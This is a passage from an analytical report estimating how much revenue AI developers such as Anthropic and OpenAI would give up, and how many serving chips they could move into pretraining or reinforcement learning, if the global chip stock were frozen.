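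This comparison has some weaknesses. If serving cost more than $3.3 billion, the average chip earned less and the gap is narrower. Nolan (2026) also reports, in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that short-term capacity cost Anthropic significantly more than its multi-year deals. The company evidently expected the last chips it rented to be worth that higher price in some use. In a freeze, rents would rise with demand, so the last chip would soon cost more.

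Batching is another reason the last chips assigned to serving can earn little. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) points out that a provider's cost per request depends on how full its machines are. In Epoch AI's simplified model of Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 chips, a batch of 100 users takes 919 milliseconds and a batch of 200 takes 969. A developer with two racks serving 100 users each could therefore serve all 200 from one rack, with a wait about 5% longer, and free the other rack.

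A developer with full racks can't add users without slowing everyone down in proportion. After months of shortage, most developers have probably filled their busiest machines already. The easiest savings would come from machines they keep in reserve, or from models that get too few requests to make large batches.

### Which customers would lose service first

Anthropic has already accepted some lost sales. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has signaled that he would rather lose customers in the short term than buy too much computing power. If the chip stock were frozen, the company would have to decide which customers to lose.

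Firms would probably cut back service to free users first. OpenAI could free up more chips this way than Anthropic could, though the savings would be limited if these users mostly get small models and short answers.

Subscribers would be next, though few would have to lose access altogether. Subscriptions brought Anthropic $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of its revenue. A Claude Pro subscriber pays $20 a month however much of the allowance they use. Anthropic can therefore reduce the allowance, or make a smaller model the default, without losing revenue until people cancel. Sonnet 5.5 costs a fifth as much per token as Fable 5.1. If those prices reflect computing costs, moving a subscriber's request from Fable to Sonnet frees four-fifths of the chip time it would have used.

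The same change helps less with customers who pay by the token, who account for the other 79% of revenue. Moving their requests to Sonnet cuts both their bills and the chips needed to serve them by four-fifths, so revenue per chip stays the same. The smaller model still helps keep customers who would otherwise leave, and Anthropic could move them back to a larger one once the training run ended.

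A developer could also offer discounts to customers who are willing to wait, as Anthropic already does for batch processing. Suppose that use in the quieter twelve hours of the day is half that in the busier twelve. If the developer could spread the work evenly, it would need only 75% as many chips for serving and could move the other quarter to training permanently. Few developers could come close to that, because people using a chatbot or a coding agent want an answer immediately. Anthropic also schedules training around peak hours, according to a source cited by Axios, so its chips are not entirely spare in quiet hours.

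Anthropic says it doesn't want some of its paying customers. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts believe that much of this revenue came from competitors distilling its models. Blocking these customers would cost Anthropic about $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion over 100 days. It would also deprive rivals of training data and, if these customers use chips in proportion to what they pay, free 5% to 7% of serving chips. But these customers have reason to hide, and Anthropic would presumably have blocked more of them already if they were easy to identify.

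Large business customers would keep their service longest. About 11,900 customers brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September, and some 40 million smaller ones brought in the rest. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, so losing one could undo the benefit of dropping a very large number of small accounts. Nearly half of revenue in the first six months came through marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run. Anthropic keeps less of that money after fees, so it would have a reason to cut those sales first. But the three companies supply its chips and own some of its shares, and it may have no power to reassign the chips that serve its models on their platforms.

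Anthropic's contracts leave it considerable freedom to choose between serving and training. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that most revenue depends on use and that much of it comes without long-term commitments. Sacra puts contracted revenue that Anthropic has not yet earned at $13.8 billion, equal to about 75 days of third-quarter sales. But customers without commitments who lose service for 100 days can also stay with a rival afterwards, so the lost sales could continue after the chips return to serving.

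### When higher prices make up for lower sales

Raising prices lets customers decide for themselves which requests to give up. The loss then depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε. When a seller offers 1% less, the price that clears the market rises by about 1/ε percent. Revenue therefore holds up or increases if ε is at most 1, and it falls if ε is above 1. For larger changes with a constant elasticity,

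revenue ∝ (quantity sold)^(1 − 1/ε)

If the price elasticity of demand is 0.8, selling 30% less raises revenue by 9%. Revenue falls by 6% if the elasticity is 1.2, and by 25% if it is 5.

A single developer normally faces a higher elasticity than the industry does, but in a freeze its rivals would also be short of chips. They could take its customers only by turning away some of their own or by moving chips out of research. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue has 30% of the market, customers see all models as interchangeable, and the market-wide elasticity is 1.2, as in OpenRouter's latest figures. The developer's loss over 100 days would then depend on how its rivals responded.

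| What rivals do | Loss if it sells 10% less | Loss if it sells 30% less |
|---|---|---|
| Serve all the lost customers at the old price | $1.8 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Sell as much as before, with no spare chips | $1.4 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Cut their own sales by the same share | $0.3 billion | $1.1 billion |

If rivals have no spare chips but don't cut their own serving, the developer's loss falls by only about a fifth. A 10% cut in serving by a company with 30% of the market reduces total supply by just 3%, which doesn't raise the price much, and rivals also benefit from the higher price. A developer of that size cutting alone would avoid losing revenue only if the market's elasticity of demand were 0.3 or less. If every developer cut by the same share, an elasticity of 1 would be enough, and the actual elasticity may already be below that. In that case, all the developers could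 move some serving chips into training without losing revenue, although any one of them would lose a lot by doing so alone.

In practice, models are not interchangeable, so a developer with a distinctive model could raise its price further before customers left. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. If all developers sold 30% less and the elasticity was 1.2, prices would rise by about 35%, adding less than 0.04% to these companies' expenses. Many could easily pay this, though their AI budgets may be much tighter than their total expenses suggest. The Information's *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost* also describes customers accepting Anthropic's higher costs.

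Recent price changes have mostly been cuts. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Parekh expects OpenAI to set prices with Anthropic's high margin in mind. Price cuts make sense when a company can serve the customers it wins. In a freeze, a developer already using all its chips would have little reason to undercut its rivals, because it would have none left for new customers. When Anthropic limited use at peak hours in the spring, OpenAI said it would double its usage limits. With a frozen stock, it could have kept that promise only by taking chips from its researchers or from other customers.

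## The view that firms would give up revenue to train

A developer that considers only revenue would move chips from serving to training until the sales it lost equaled the revenue it gained from a better model. It would move more if it expected the better model to speed up research on every later model. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the first firm to achieve it might pull far ahead of its rivals.

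Moving 30% of Anthropic's serving chips into training for 100 days would cost about $5.5 billion if those chips earned average revenue. PitchBook (2026) uses a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic. If winning the race would double that value, the diversion would pay for itself by raising the chance of winning by 0.6 percentage points. Nobody can measure the value of winning or how much one diversion changes the odds, so a calculation like this can justify giving up almost any amount of revenue. Firms' chip allocations and statements to investors are better evidence of whether they think this way.

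### Patel's argument

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, makes the fullest public case for this view in an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will both give customers a shrinking share of their chips, and says that few people agree.

Patel puts the current split of computing at 50% for research, 10% for the runs that produce new models and 40% for serving. A megawatt of computing costs $10 million to $15 million a year and brings in $30 million to $40 million when used for serving, though Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million. If revenue rose to $60 million or $70 million per megawatt, a developer could keep serving at 40% and pay the extra profit to shareholders. Patel expects executives and boards to move chips into research instead, because they believe that more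 advanced AI will earn far more than serving today's customers does. Patel thinks developers serve so many customers only to expand their training fleets.

The figures imply a minimum amount of serving. To pay for all its computing out of sales, a developer needs

serving share = cost per megawatt ÷ revenue per serving megawatt

If each megawatt of computing costs $12.5 million and each megawatt used for serving earns $35 million, a developer must use at least 36% of its chips for serving to cover its computing bill. If each serving megawatt earns $65 million, the minimum falls to 19%.

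Patel cites Anthropic as evidence that the shift has begun. The company kept adding computing while its revenue growth leveled off, so Patel concludes that more of the new chips must have gone to research. Later figures fit this account. Anthropic's computing bill rose by 76% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its revenue rose by 47%. But the company was also paying more for short-term capacity, cutting prices and going through a weak period for its models, any of which could make costs grow faster than revenue.

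Patel also notes that OpenAI reserves some of its fastest service for its own staff. OpenAI also sells that service to the trading firm Jane Street, so the practice shows only that researchers compete with customers for chips.

Anthropic's filing supports the view more directly. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop" by using its models to build better ones. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement among the safety risks the company discloses. Companies have legal reasons to disclose every serious risk, and neither statement commits Anthropic to putting research ahead of sales. But investors who buy the shares can't easily complain later that they didn't know the plan.

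### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within three years. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to it, predicted how the leading developer would divide its computing.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
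| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| External customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess. It assumes that the leader will delay releasing its best models in 2027 because they are so useful for its own research.

Dean's forecast of total computing has held up well so far. Dean expected the leader to average a million H100e in 2025, and OpenAI averaged about 0.9 million if its fleet grew at a constant rate. The forecast of the share used to serve customers was less accurate. Dean expected 30%, but OpenAI devoted about half of its 2025 computing spending to serving and Anthropic devoted 40%. Anthropic's share then fell below a third in the first half of 2026, close to Dean's forecast of 28%.

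Dean seems to err most in dividing up research computing. Final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024. Dean's 40% probably includes some runs that never led to a release, but Patel's estimate for 2026 is also low, at 10%.

Sales have also outpaced the forecast. Dean expected the leader to earn $45 billion in 2026 and spend $40 billion on computing. Anthropic had earned $33 billion by the end of September and would pass $50 billion for the year if the fourth quarter matched the third. Its computing spending reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion only in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Each dollar Anthropic spent on computing therefore brought in more revenue than Dean expected, so diverting computing from customers to training would cost it more revenue.

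In Dean's figures for 2027, the share of the leading developer's fleet that serves customers falls from 28% to 13%, but the fleet grows from 4 million to 15 million H100e, so the number of chips serving customers rises from 1.1 million to about 2 million. Patel is also describing companies whose fleets roughly triple each year. If a developer's fleet stayed the same size, the same fall in share would remove more than half of the chips that serve customers. Neither forecast covers whether a firm would accept that.

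The chips would not necessarily go to one large training run, either. Dean forecasts that experiments will gain the most, while training runs will fall to half their former share. A developer that adopted this split with a fixed chip stock would cut both its serving and its training runs in half. Patel says that pretraining Anthropic's Mythos took less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had gigawatts available. At OpenAI's average of 890 H100e per megawatt and 30% utilization, 200 megawatts over two months would give about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or half of Grok 4's training compute. However, Patel expects the line between research and training to blur as models begin to learn continually.

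### Chips for a developer's own researchers

Researchers now use a lot of serving capacity. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI rose from $14 in late March to more than $600 in mid-August, according to Tunguz, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median had reached $2,400 by November, at customer prices. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that use had grown faster in research than in any other department.

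These sums can be converted into chips by assuming that an H100e earns $10.30 an hour, as Anthropic's average serving chip did in the third quarter. A thousand researchers at the median would then use about 9,700 H100e around the clock, or 0.6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If each used $23,000 a day, they would need 93,000 H100e, or 5% of the fleet. The true figure per thousand researchers is probably in between, because a few heavy users pull the average above the median.

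If customers would have bought the same capacity, OpenAI is giving up almost $0.9 billion a year for every thousand researchers at the median. It evidently values their work at least that highly. The amount is still small compared with its computing budget, but it quadrupled in about two months. At one doubling a month, the 9,700 H100e would reach half of the end-2025 fleet in six and a half months. Dean argues that additional AI researchers are of little use without chips for their experiments, which is a reason to expect a limit well before then.

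The agents' performance also varies by task. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 79% of those that involved checking on training runs. They failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models. For now, then, agents are weakest at some of the work that would help most, because better code of this kind would free up serving chips during a freeze.

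METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR and Tadepalli disagree on how much of the speedup came from AI's help and how much from additional research computing. Either explanation is a reason to keep chips for research instead of using them to serve customers, but the first favors running agents on those chips and the second favors running experiments.

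Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a more extreme possibility, in which AI improves algorithms and so repeatedly speeds up its own progress without any new hardware. The evidence on whether a shortage of computing for experiments would prevent this is inconclusive. But a firm that expected such a speed-up would have a strong reason to favor research in a freeze, when better software would be the main remaining source of progress.

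### Keeping the strongest models internal

A developer could go further and not sell its best model at all. Patel asks why Anthropic wouldn't keep a model to itself for six months if progress were accelerating, since those six months would then be worth more. In August, Patel complained that OpenAI was holding back Astra and had not deployed it widely among its own staff. OpenAI has since released it, so the delay was short.

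By late November, Axios had reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

A firm that treats training as an ordinary investment loses money on a model it never sells, unless the model improves something else the firm sells. If the firm kept training such models, that would be good evidence that it values faster research more than sales. But the employees were concerned about safety, and some wanted all training to stop, which would free chips for customers. If a developer holds back a model, Patel expects its revenue per megawatt to stall or fall as rivals catch up with the older models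 it still sells, leaving it less able to outbid others for chips.

### What sales pay for

Rent on chips is the most immediate reason for a firm to protect its sales. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic is getting more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Investors have committed $34.5 billion in loans to a separate company, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If the rent repays the loans evenly over those five years at about 6% interest, Anthropic will owe about $8 billion a year once all the chips are in place.

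The chips are collateral for the debt, most of which Broadcom guarantees. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the chips to be sold. A developer that gave up too much revenue could therefore lose the chips it was trying to train on. In a freeze, Broadcom would easily find another user for them.

Anthropic could still afford a single diversion. Huxiu puts its cash at $131.65 billion, enough to pay for computing at the third-quarter rate for more than three years with no sales. The $5.5 billion loss would use about 4% of it. A permanent cut would be harder to sustain, because Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter even with all its customers. Its obligations are also growing, as are OpenAI's. Parekh put OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion in September and Anthropic's at $517 billion.

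Shareholders might also object. Dwarkesh Patel, the interview's host and no relation to Dylan Patel, gives the example of a developer with 20 gigawatts that raises training's share from 60% to 70%. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, the developer would give up $200 billion of revenue a year. Investors are counting on substantial growth. According to PitchBook's analysis, the $965 billion valuation requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030.

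Public shareholders have little power to stop Anthropic, however. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the directors. This gives the leadership freedom to give up sales for research. But the public purpose is the responsible development of AI, so the leadership could also use that freedom to train less. Shareholders can still sell, and a low share price would make it more expensive to raise money and to pay employees in stock.

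Losing customers could cost a firm more than the sales it misses during the training run. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention rate is about 900%, meaning its existing customers together were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A customer who leaves takes future growth in spending to a rival. In a freeze, however, Anthropic could not grow this much anyway, because it would have no new chips to serve the extra demand.

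Some customers come back for a better model. According to 许 in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, OpenAI stalled in early 2026, then quickly recovered its sales to businesses with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Codex. This suggests that a developer could give up revenue temporarily and win it back, but OpenAI hadn't cut those customers off. A business that loses service in the middle of its work may be slower to return than one that left for a better product.

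### Developers with other income

Google and Meta pay for their chips with advertising revenue, so they don't need model sales to fund them. If Meta's laboratory used all of its roughly one million H100e for a single 100-day training run, the run would reach about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 30% utilization. Meta would have to pause its AI products and experiments during the run, but advertising, its main source of revenue, would continue.

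Meta's advertising revenue is roughly $28 an hour for each H100e in its core business, almost three times what Anthropic's average serving chip earned. Meta would keep much of this revenue with fewer chips, so the average overstates what it would lose by moving some of them out of advertising. Dean still expects Meta to devote 80% of its computing to advanced AI by the end of 2027 and Google 90%, up from around 30% each in 2024 and about half each by the end of 2025.

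Google has less freedom to move chips to training than its income suggests, because it has promised so many to others. Its deal with Anthropic alone is worth about $114.5 billion, according to Huxiu. 许 reports that Google's long TPU leases have no clause letting it take the chips back, and that the resulting shortage has driven leading researchers out of DeepMind. SpaceX kept the right to take its chips back when it rented Colossus to Anthropic at three to four times the market price.

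Patel sees Meta and SpaceX as the only plausible challengers for third place, since both build data centers before they have tenants. They can then use the chips themselves or rent them out at a large profit. If they train, they give up that rent, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales help push up. Forlini notes Anthropic's warning in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's.

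### How a freeze would change the choice

A freeze would weaken the reason Patel gives for serving customers, because developers could no longer spend the revenue on newly made chips. They could still spend it on renting existing ones. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to win most of the world's computing capacity, and in a freeze they would bid against each other for capacity as contracts ended. A developer that had given up sales would have less to bid. This disadvantage would matter most for capacity on short contracts and much less for chips on five-year leases.

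An AI developer would also have less need to please investors, since it would no longer be raising money for expansion. It would avoid some future bills too. The lenders financing Anthropic's TPUs release their money in about 16 stages as the equipment is delivered, so no debt would build up for chips that could not be made. But data center developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centers that Anthropic will rent through a company called Fluidstack. At one site, Fluidstack starts paying rent as each building is finished, so if the chips didn't arrive, Fluidstack, and perhaps Anthropic, could be paying for empty buildings.

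Higher prices would make the remaining rent easier to cover. Patel thinks developers are on a path to earning $100 million per serving megawatt. If a shortage raised prices enough to reach that figure while existing leases stayed at $12.5 million per megawatt, a developer could pay its whole computing bill with an eighth of its chips serving customers, close to Dean's forecast for late 2027. It would also have to pay salaries and other expenses, which at Anthropic came to about $7.7 billion in the third quarter, on top of $9.9 billion for computing. At that ratio, covering all its expenses would take about 22% of the chips, or somewhat less if the other costs fell along with sales.

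## Whether serving chips can be turned into a training cluster

A developer can use a serving chip for training only if the chip's design and network suit training, it isn't needed to serve customers during the run, and the developer has the right to reassign it. All four views of what firms would do assume instead that chips can move freely between serving and training.

### Why pretraining needs a fast network

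A frontier model is too large for one chip, so engineers split the work across many. In tensor parallelism, chips split each multiplication and exchange partial results many times per step. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers. Both methods spread one copy of the model over a group of chips. Data parallelism then gives each group its own part of the batch. After every batch, the groups average their gradients, the calculated adjustments to the parameters, so all copies stay identical.

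Serving doesn't need this last step, so groups like the 96 H100s in the LMSYS test can work separately. For a model with a trillion parameters, each set of gradients exchanged in pretraining takes up 2 terabytes in 16-bit numbers. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) would take 27 minutes to send it, while a large run may process a batch every five seconds.

Developers build special networks for this traffic. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the company's Fairwater data centers, where a single network can join hundreds of thousands of GPUs at 800 Gbps each. OpenAI uses a networking system called MRC in all its largest GB200 clusters, including those at Fairwater and at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-5.5. Serving chips at sites like these could join a pretraining run quickly. A site with fast links only within each group of chips would first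 need new switches and cables. A production halt in Taiwan could make those switches scarce too.

### Training across several sites

A training run can also span several sites if the links between them are fast enough. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the chips take about five seconds to process each batch. To add no more than 5% to the training time, the sites must exchange gradients in under a quarter of a second. Signals take 24 milliseconds to cover the distance, which leaves most of that time for sending the data. Each link would need to carry 6 million Gbps, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would still cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

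A trillion-parameter model would need about 80,000 Gbps to exchange gradients in the same time. Microsoft is building links between sites and laid more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in one year. But laying fiber to a remote serving site takes more than a few days, so at the start of a freeze a developer would have to use its existing links.

Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, first with all of them near Chicago, then with half of them 1,000 kilometers away in Virginia. The divided run ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, and utilization fell from 51% to 49%. The chips at each site combined their gradients before exchanging them with the other site, mostly while still computing. This is good evidence that distance alone slows training only slightly. But the test was small and used dedicated data center links.

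Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo needs much less bandwidth because each site trains its own copy of the model, and the copies don't have to stay identical. The software divides the parameters into 24 pieces and combines the sites' changes to one piece at each step, so it combines each piece once every 24 steps. Slow or failed sites can catch up later. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports a simulated bandwidth of 0.84 Gbps for eight data centers, against 198 Gbps for the conventional method. Google DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than conventional training would have been on those links.

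The resulting models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. In the main comparison, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for the conventional version. If the bandwidth needed grows in proportion to parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 170 Gbps, which is feasible between many large data centers.

Nobody outside the leading developers knows whether this works for a frontier model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares quality only for models of up to 9 billion parameters. Its 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one ten-thousandth of the compute used by 100,000 H100e in a 100-day run. The results improve relative to conventional training as the models and datasets grow. A related system, *DiLoCoX* (2025), is designed for models with more than 100 billion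 parameters.

The method also tolerates chip failures better, which helps with an aging chip stock. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, conventional training did useful work only 58% of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 88%.

### Chips that are hard to combine

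Some chips would be a poor fit for pretraining even with perfect links. OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip to run language models, not to train new ones (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). According to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), the chip's fast network connects at most 2,048 chips, far fewer than a frontier pretraining run uses.

Jalapeño would matter little if a freeze began soon. OpenAI plans to install the first chips by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output in late 2027. In a later freeze, chips like these could form a large part of the serving fleet. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three open-weight models. Such chips would still help a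 developer train, because each one that takes over customers' requests frees a more flexible chip. The developer would have difficulty only if it had already moved all its flexible chips to training and wanted more.

Older chips can be used in training alongside newer ones without making the newer ones wait. In conventional training, the fastest chips wait for the slowest after every batch. DeepMind tested a mix of two TPU generations in which the slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest, and added further random delays. The chips did useful work 84% of the time when every group waited for the others and 100% of the time when they didn't have to, and the model was about as good either way.

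That test used only Google's chips, which share the same software. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Trainium made up 52% of the fleet's power capacity at the end of 2025. Trainium provides less computing per watt, so its share of the fleet in H100e was about 45%. Anthropic can serve customers from all of these chips by putting separate copies of a model on each type. To pretrain one model on all of them, it would need training software for each type that gave closely matching results, and a way to combine the updates. A run on a single type of chip would be safer, but would leave out more than half of the fleet's computing capacity.

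### Reinforcement learning on scattered chips

Reinforcement learning needs much less communication between distant sites. Scattered chips can generate the model's attempts while a central cluster scores them and updates the parameters. The attempts are text, so they are small. The larger transfer is the updated model, which the central cluster has to send to the scattered chips every few steps. The scattered chips don't need to exchange anything with each other.

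Sending a trillion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers over a 10 Gbps line would take 27 minutes, as long as sending its gradients. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning usually changes each parameter by too little for a 16-bit number to record, so most of the stored parameters stay the same from one step to the next. The central cluster can therefore send only the ones that changed. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) does this and reduces the data by a factor of up to about 100 without altering the training results. A 100-fold reduction would cut the 27 minutes to 16 seconds.

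Some systems use the same chips for customers and training. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), one inference service handles customers' requests and generates attempts for reinforcement learning. The chips that update the model are in a separate pool and send out new parameters every two training steps. A developer with such a system can move capacity from customers to training by changing which requests the service accepts.

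*ROSE* (2026) describes a way to borrow serving chips without turning customers away. The software keeps the model in training loaded on the serving chips, next to the models that customers use. It generates attempts whenever a chip has spare time, within limits on how long customers may wait. The software copies new versions of the model to other clusters in the background, because each copy can take 145 seconds at most.

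The chips can even belong to different clouds. *AuroraRL* (2026) connected rented GPUs in several clouds over ordinary links and produced 21% to 59% more tokens per dollar than tightly connected clusters. The run also continued when a cloud company took some of the GPUs back.

The number of scattered chips a training run can use depends on how much of its work is writing attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) measured this share on 16 Huawei chips training a 32-billion-parameter model. The system spent 49% of its time writing attempts when answers were ordinary and 58% when they included long chains of reasoning. If the proportions stayed the same at larger scale, each chip in the central cluster could keep 1 to 1.4 scattered chips busy. OpenAI had roughly as many research chips as serving chips in 2025, so its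 research chips could in principle have used the entire serving fleet. Long agent tasks would probably raise the ratio of scattered to central chips further.

Reinforcement learning improves a model that already exists, so a developer that wants a larger one must first pretrain it on well-connected chips. Scattered chips can help with pretraining only indirectly, by generating synthetic data.

### Using the quiet hours

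How much computing a developer gains by moving serving chips to other work at night, as DeepSeek did, depends on how far customer use falls. As an illustration, suppose that OpenAI's 870,000 serving H100e are fully busy at the peak and that use falls by 40% for eight hours each night:

870,000 × 0.40 × 8 hours ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours per night.

This equals 116,000 chips running all day, or 13% of the serving fleet. At 30% utilisation, the chips would do about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each night and 3 × 10²⁶ over 100 nights, around 60% of Grok 4's training compute. If switching between jobs takes half an hour at each end of the night, the total falls by an eighth.

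The real drop in demand at night may be smaller, since OpenAI has users in many time zones. Developers already use some of the spare chips for training and discounted batch work, so only chips that now sit idle at night would add to a developer's total computing.

Conventional pretraining makes poor use of chips that are only intermittently available. DeepMind simulated a training run with four permanent groups of chips and up to twelve more that joined part of the time. Half of the computation ran on the permanent groups alone. Twelve extra groups could make the other half four times as fast, so the shortest possible training time was 62.5% of the time without them. Decoupled DiLoCo essentially matched this, at 62%. Conventional training took 80%, and adding four or fewer groups made it slower than adding none, because it had to stop and copy the model to each new group. The model had only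 2 billion parameters, and a much larger one would take longer to copy.

### Leases and hosted models

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of their chips, but renting doesn't in itself prevent them from switching chips from serving to training. A tenant that controls the machines can usually decide how to use them. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so the same chips stay in its fleet for years.

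Chips that cloud companies use to host a lab's models are harder for the lab to redirect to training. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on chips outside OpenAI's fleet, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has received none of the revenue from this hosting since a renegotiation in April 2026. OpenAI would therefore lose no direct revenue if Microsoft stopped, but it has no evident way to claim the chips.

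Hosted models matter more for Anthropic because they used about a quarter of its serving compute in 2025. If marketplace sales used chips in proportion to revenue, that share had risen to nearly half by mid-2026, and Anthropic would then control only slightly more than half of the chips that serve its customers.

Developers keep some of the remaining chips in serving to meet their promises to customers. A developer that guarantees speed or availability needs enough capacity for sudden surges, so it can't move every chip that is idle at average demand to training. It could break the promise and pay compensation, which may be small compared with the value of the chips, but it could lose the customer.

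SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic shows how quickly a whole cluster can switch to a new user. The companies announced the deal in early May 2026, and Anthropic began renting the site's 280,000 to 300,000 H100e that month. *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic received a discount for May and June. SpaceX will earn more than $40 billion if the lease runs to May 2029. The full rent is at most about $6 an hour per H100e, and less if we count the part of Colossus 2 that Anthropic also rents.

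Tom Brown, who heads computing at Anthropic, wrote that the company would use Colossus for inference. This transfer moved chips from training to serving, the opposite of a diversion. It shows that a large training site can start serving another company's customers within weeks, but not that a site built only for serving could be turned to training. Colossus already has the network for a large training run, so the chips serving Claude there are among the easiest to move back.

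Either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice, which would matter a great deal in a freeze. SpaceX could take back Colossus 1 and, in 100 days at 30% utilisation, complete a run of 7 to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about one and a half times the size of Grok 4. Including the notice period, this would take a little over six months, and SpaceX would forgo up to $4.1 billion in rent during the training. If the lease allows training, Anthropic could begin sooner, since it already has the chips. But it couldn't be sure of finishing a 100-day run, because SpaceX could take the chips back on 90 days' notice.

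### How many serving chips could join one run

The share of serving chips that could join a training run depends on the kind of training and the developer. For conventional pretraining, Anthropic's best option is probably the Trainium campus in Indiana, which held about 40% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. If serving is spread evenly across the fleet and Anthropic controls 50% to 75% of its serving chips, it could move 20% to 30% of all its serving chips into such a run.

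OpenAI has mostly Nvidia chips and controls its own fleet, so the number of serving chips it could use for training depends on how many are at large, well-connected sites. Fairwater Wisconsin, which OpenAI probably uses, had 446,000 H100e in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Research may already occupy much of the best-connected capacity, in which case more of the serving is at smaller sites. A reasonable guess is that OpenAI could use between a third and two-thirds of its serving chips in a pretraining run.

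For reinforcement learning, who controls the chips and what customers have been promised matter more than networks. The table assumes that each developer must reserve for customers 10% to 30% of the serving chips it controls. The figures for quiet hours use the illustrative 40% trough and give the number of chips averaged over the whole day.

| Type of run | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts for reinforcement learning | 35–68% | 70–90% |
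| Conventional pretraining | 20–30% | 33–67% |
| Either kind, in quiet hours only | 7–10% | 13% |

These ranges are judgments, because neither company publishes where its serving chips are. They also leave out the cost of lost sales, which would usually stop a developer well before it reached the higher figures. If low-bandwidth methods work at frontier scale and across different types of chips, Anthropic could use about as many serving chips for pretraining as for reinforcement learning.

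## Whether governments could force the reallocation

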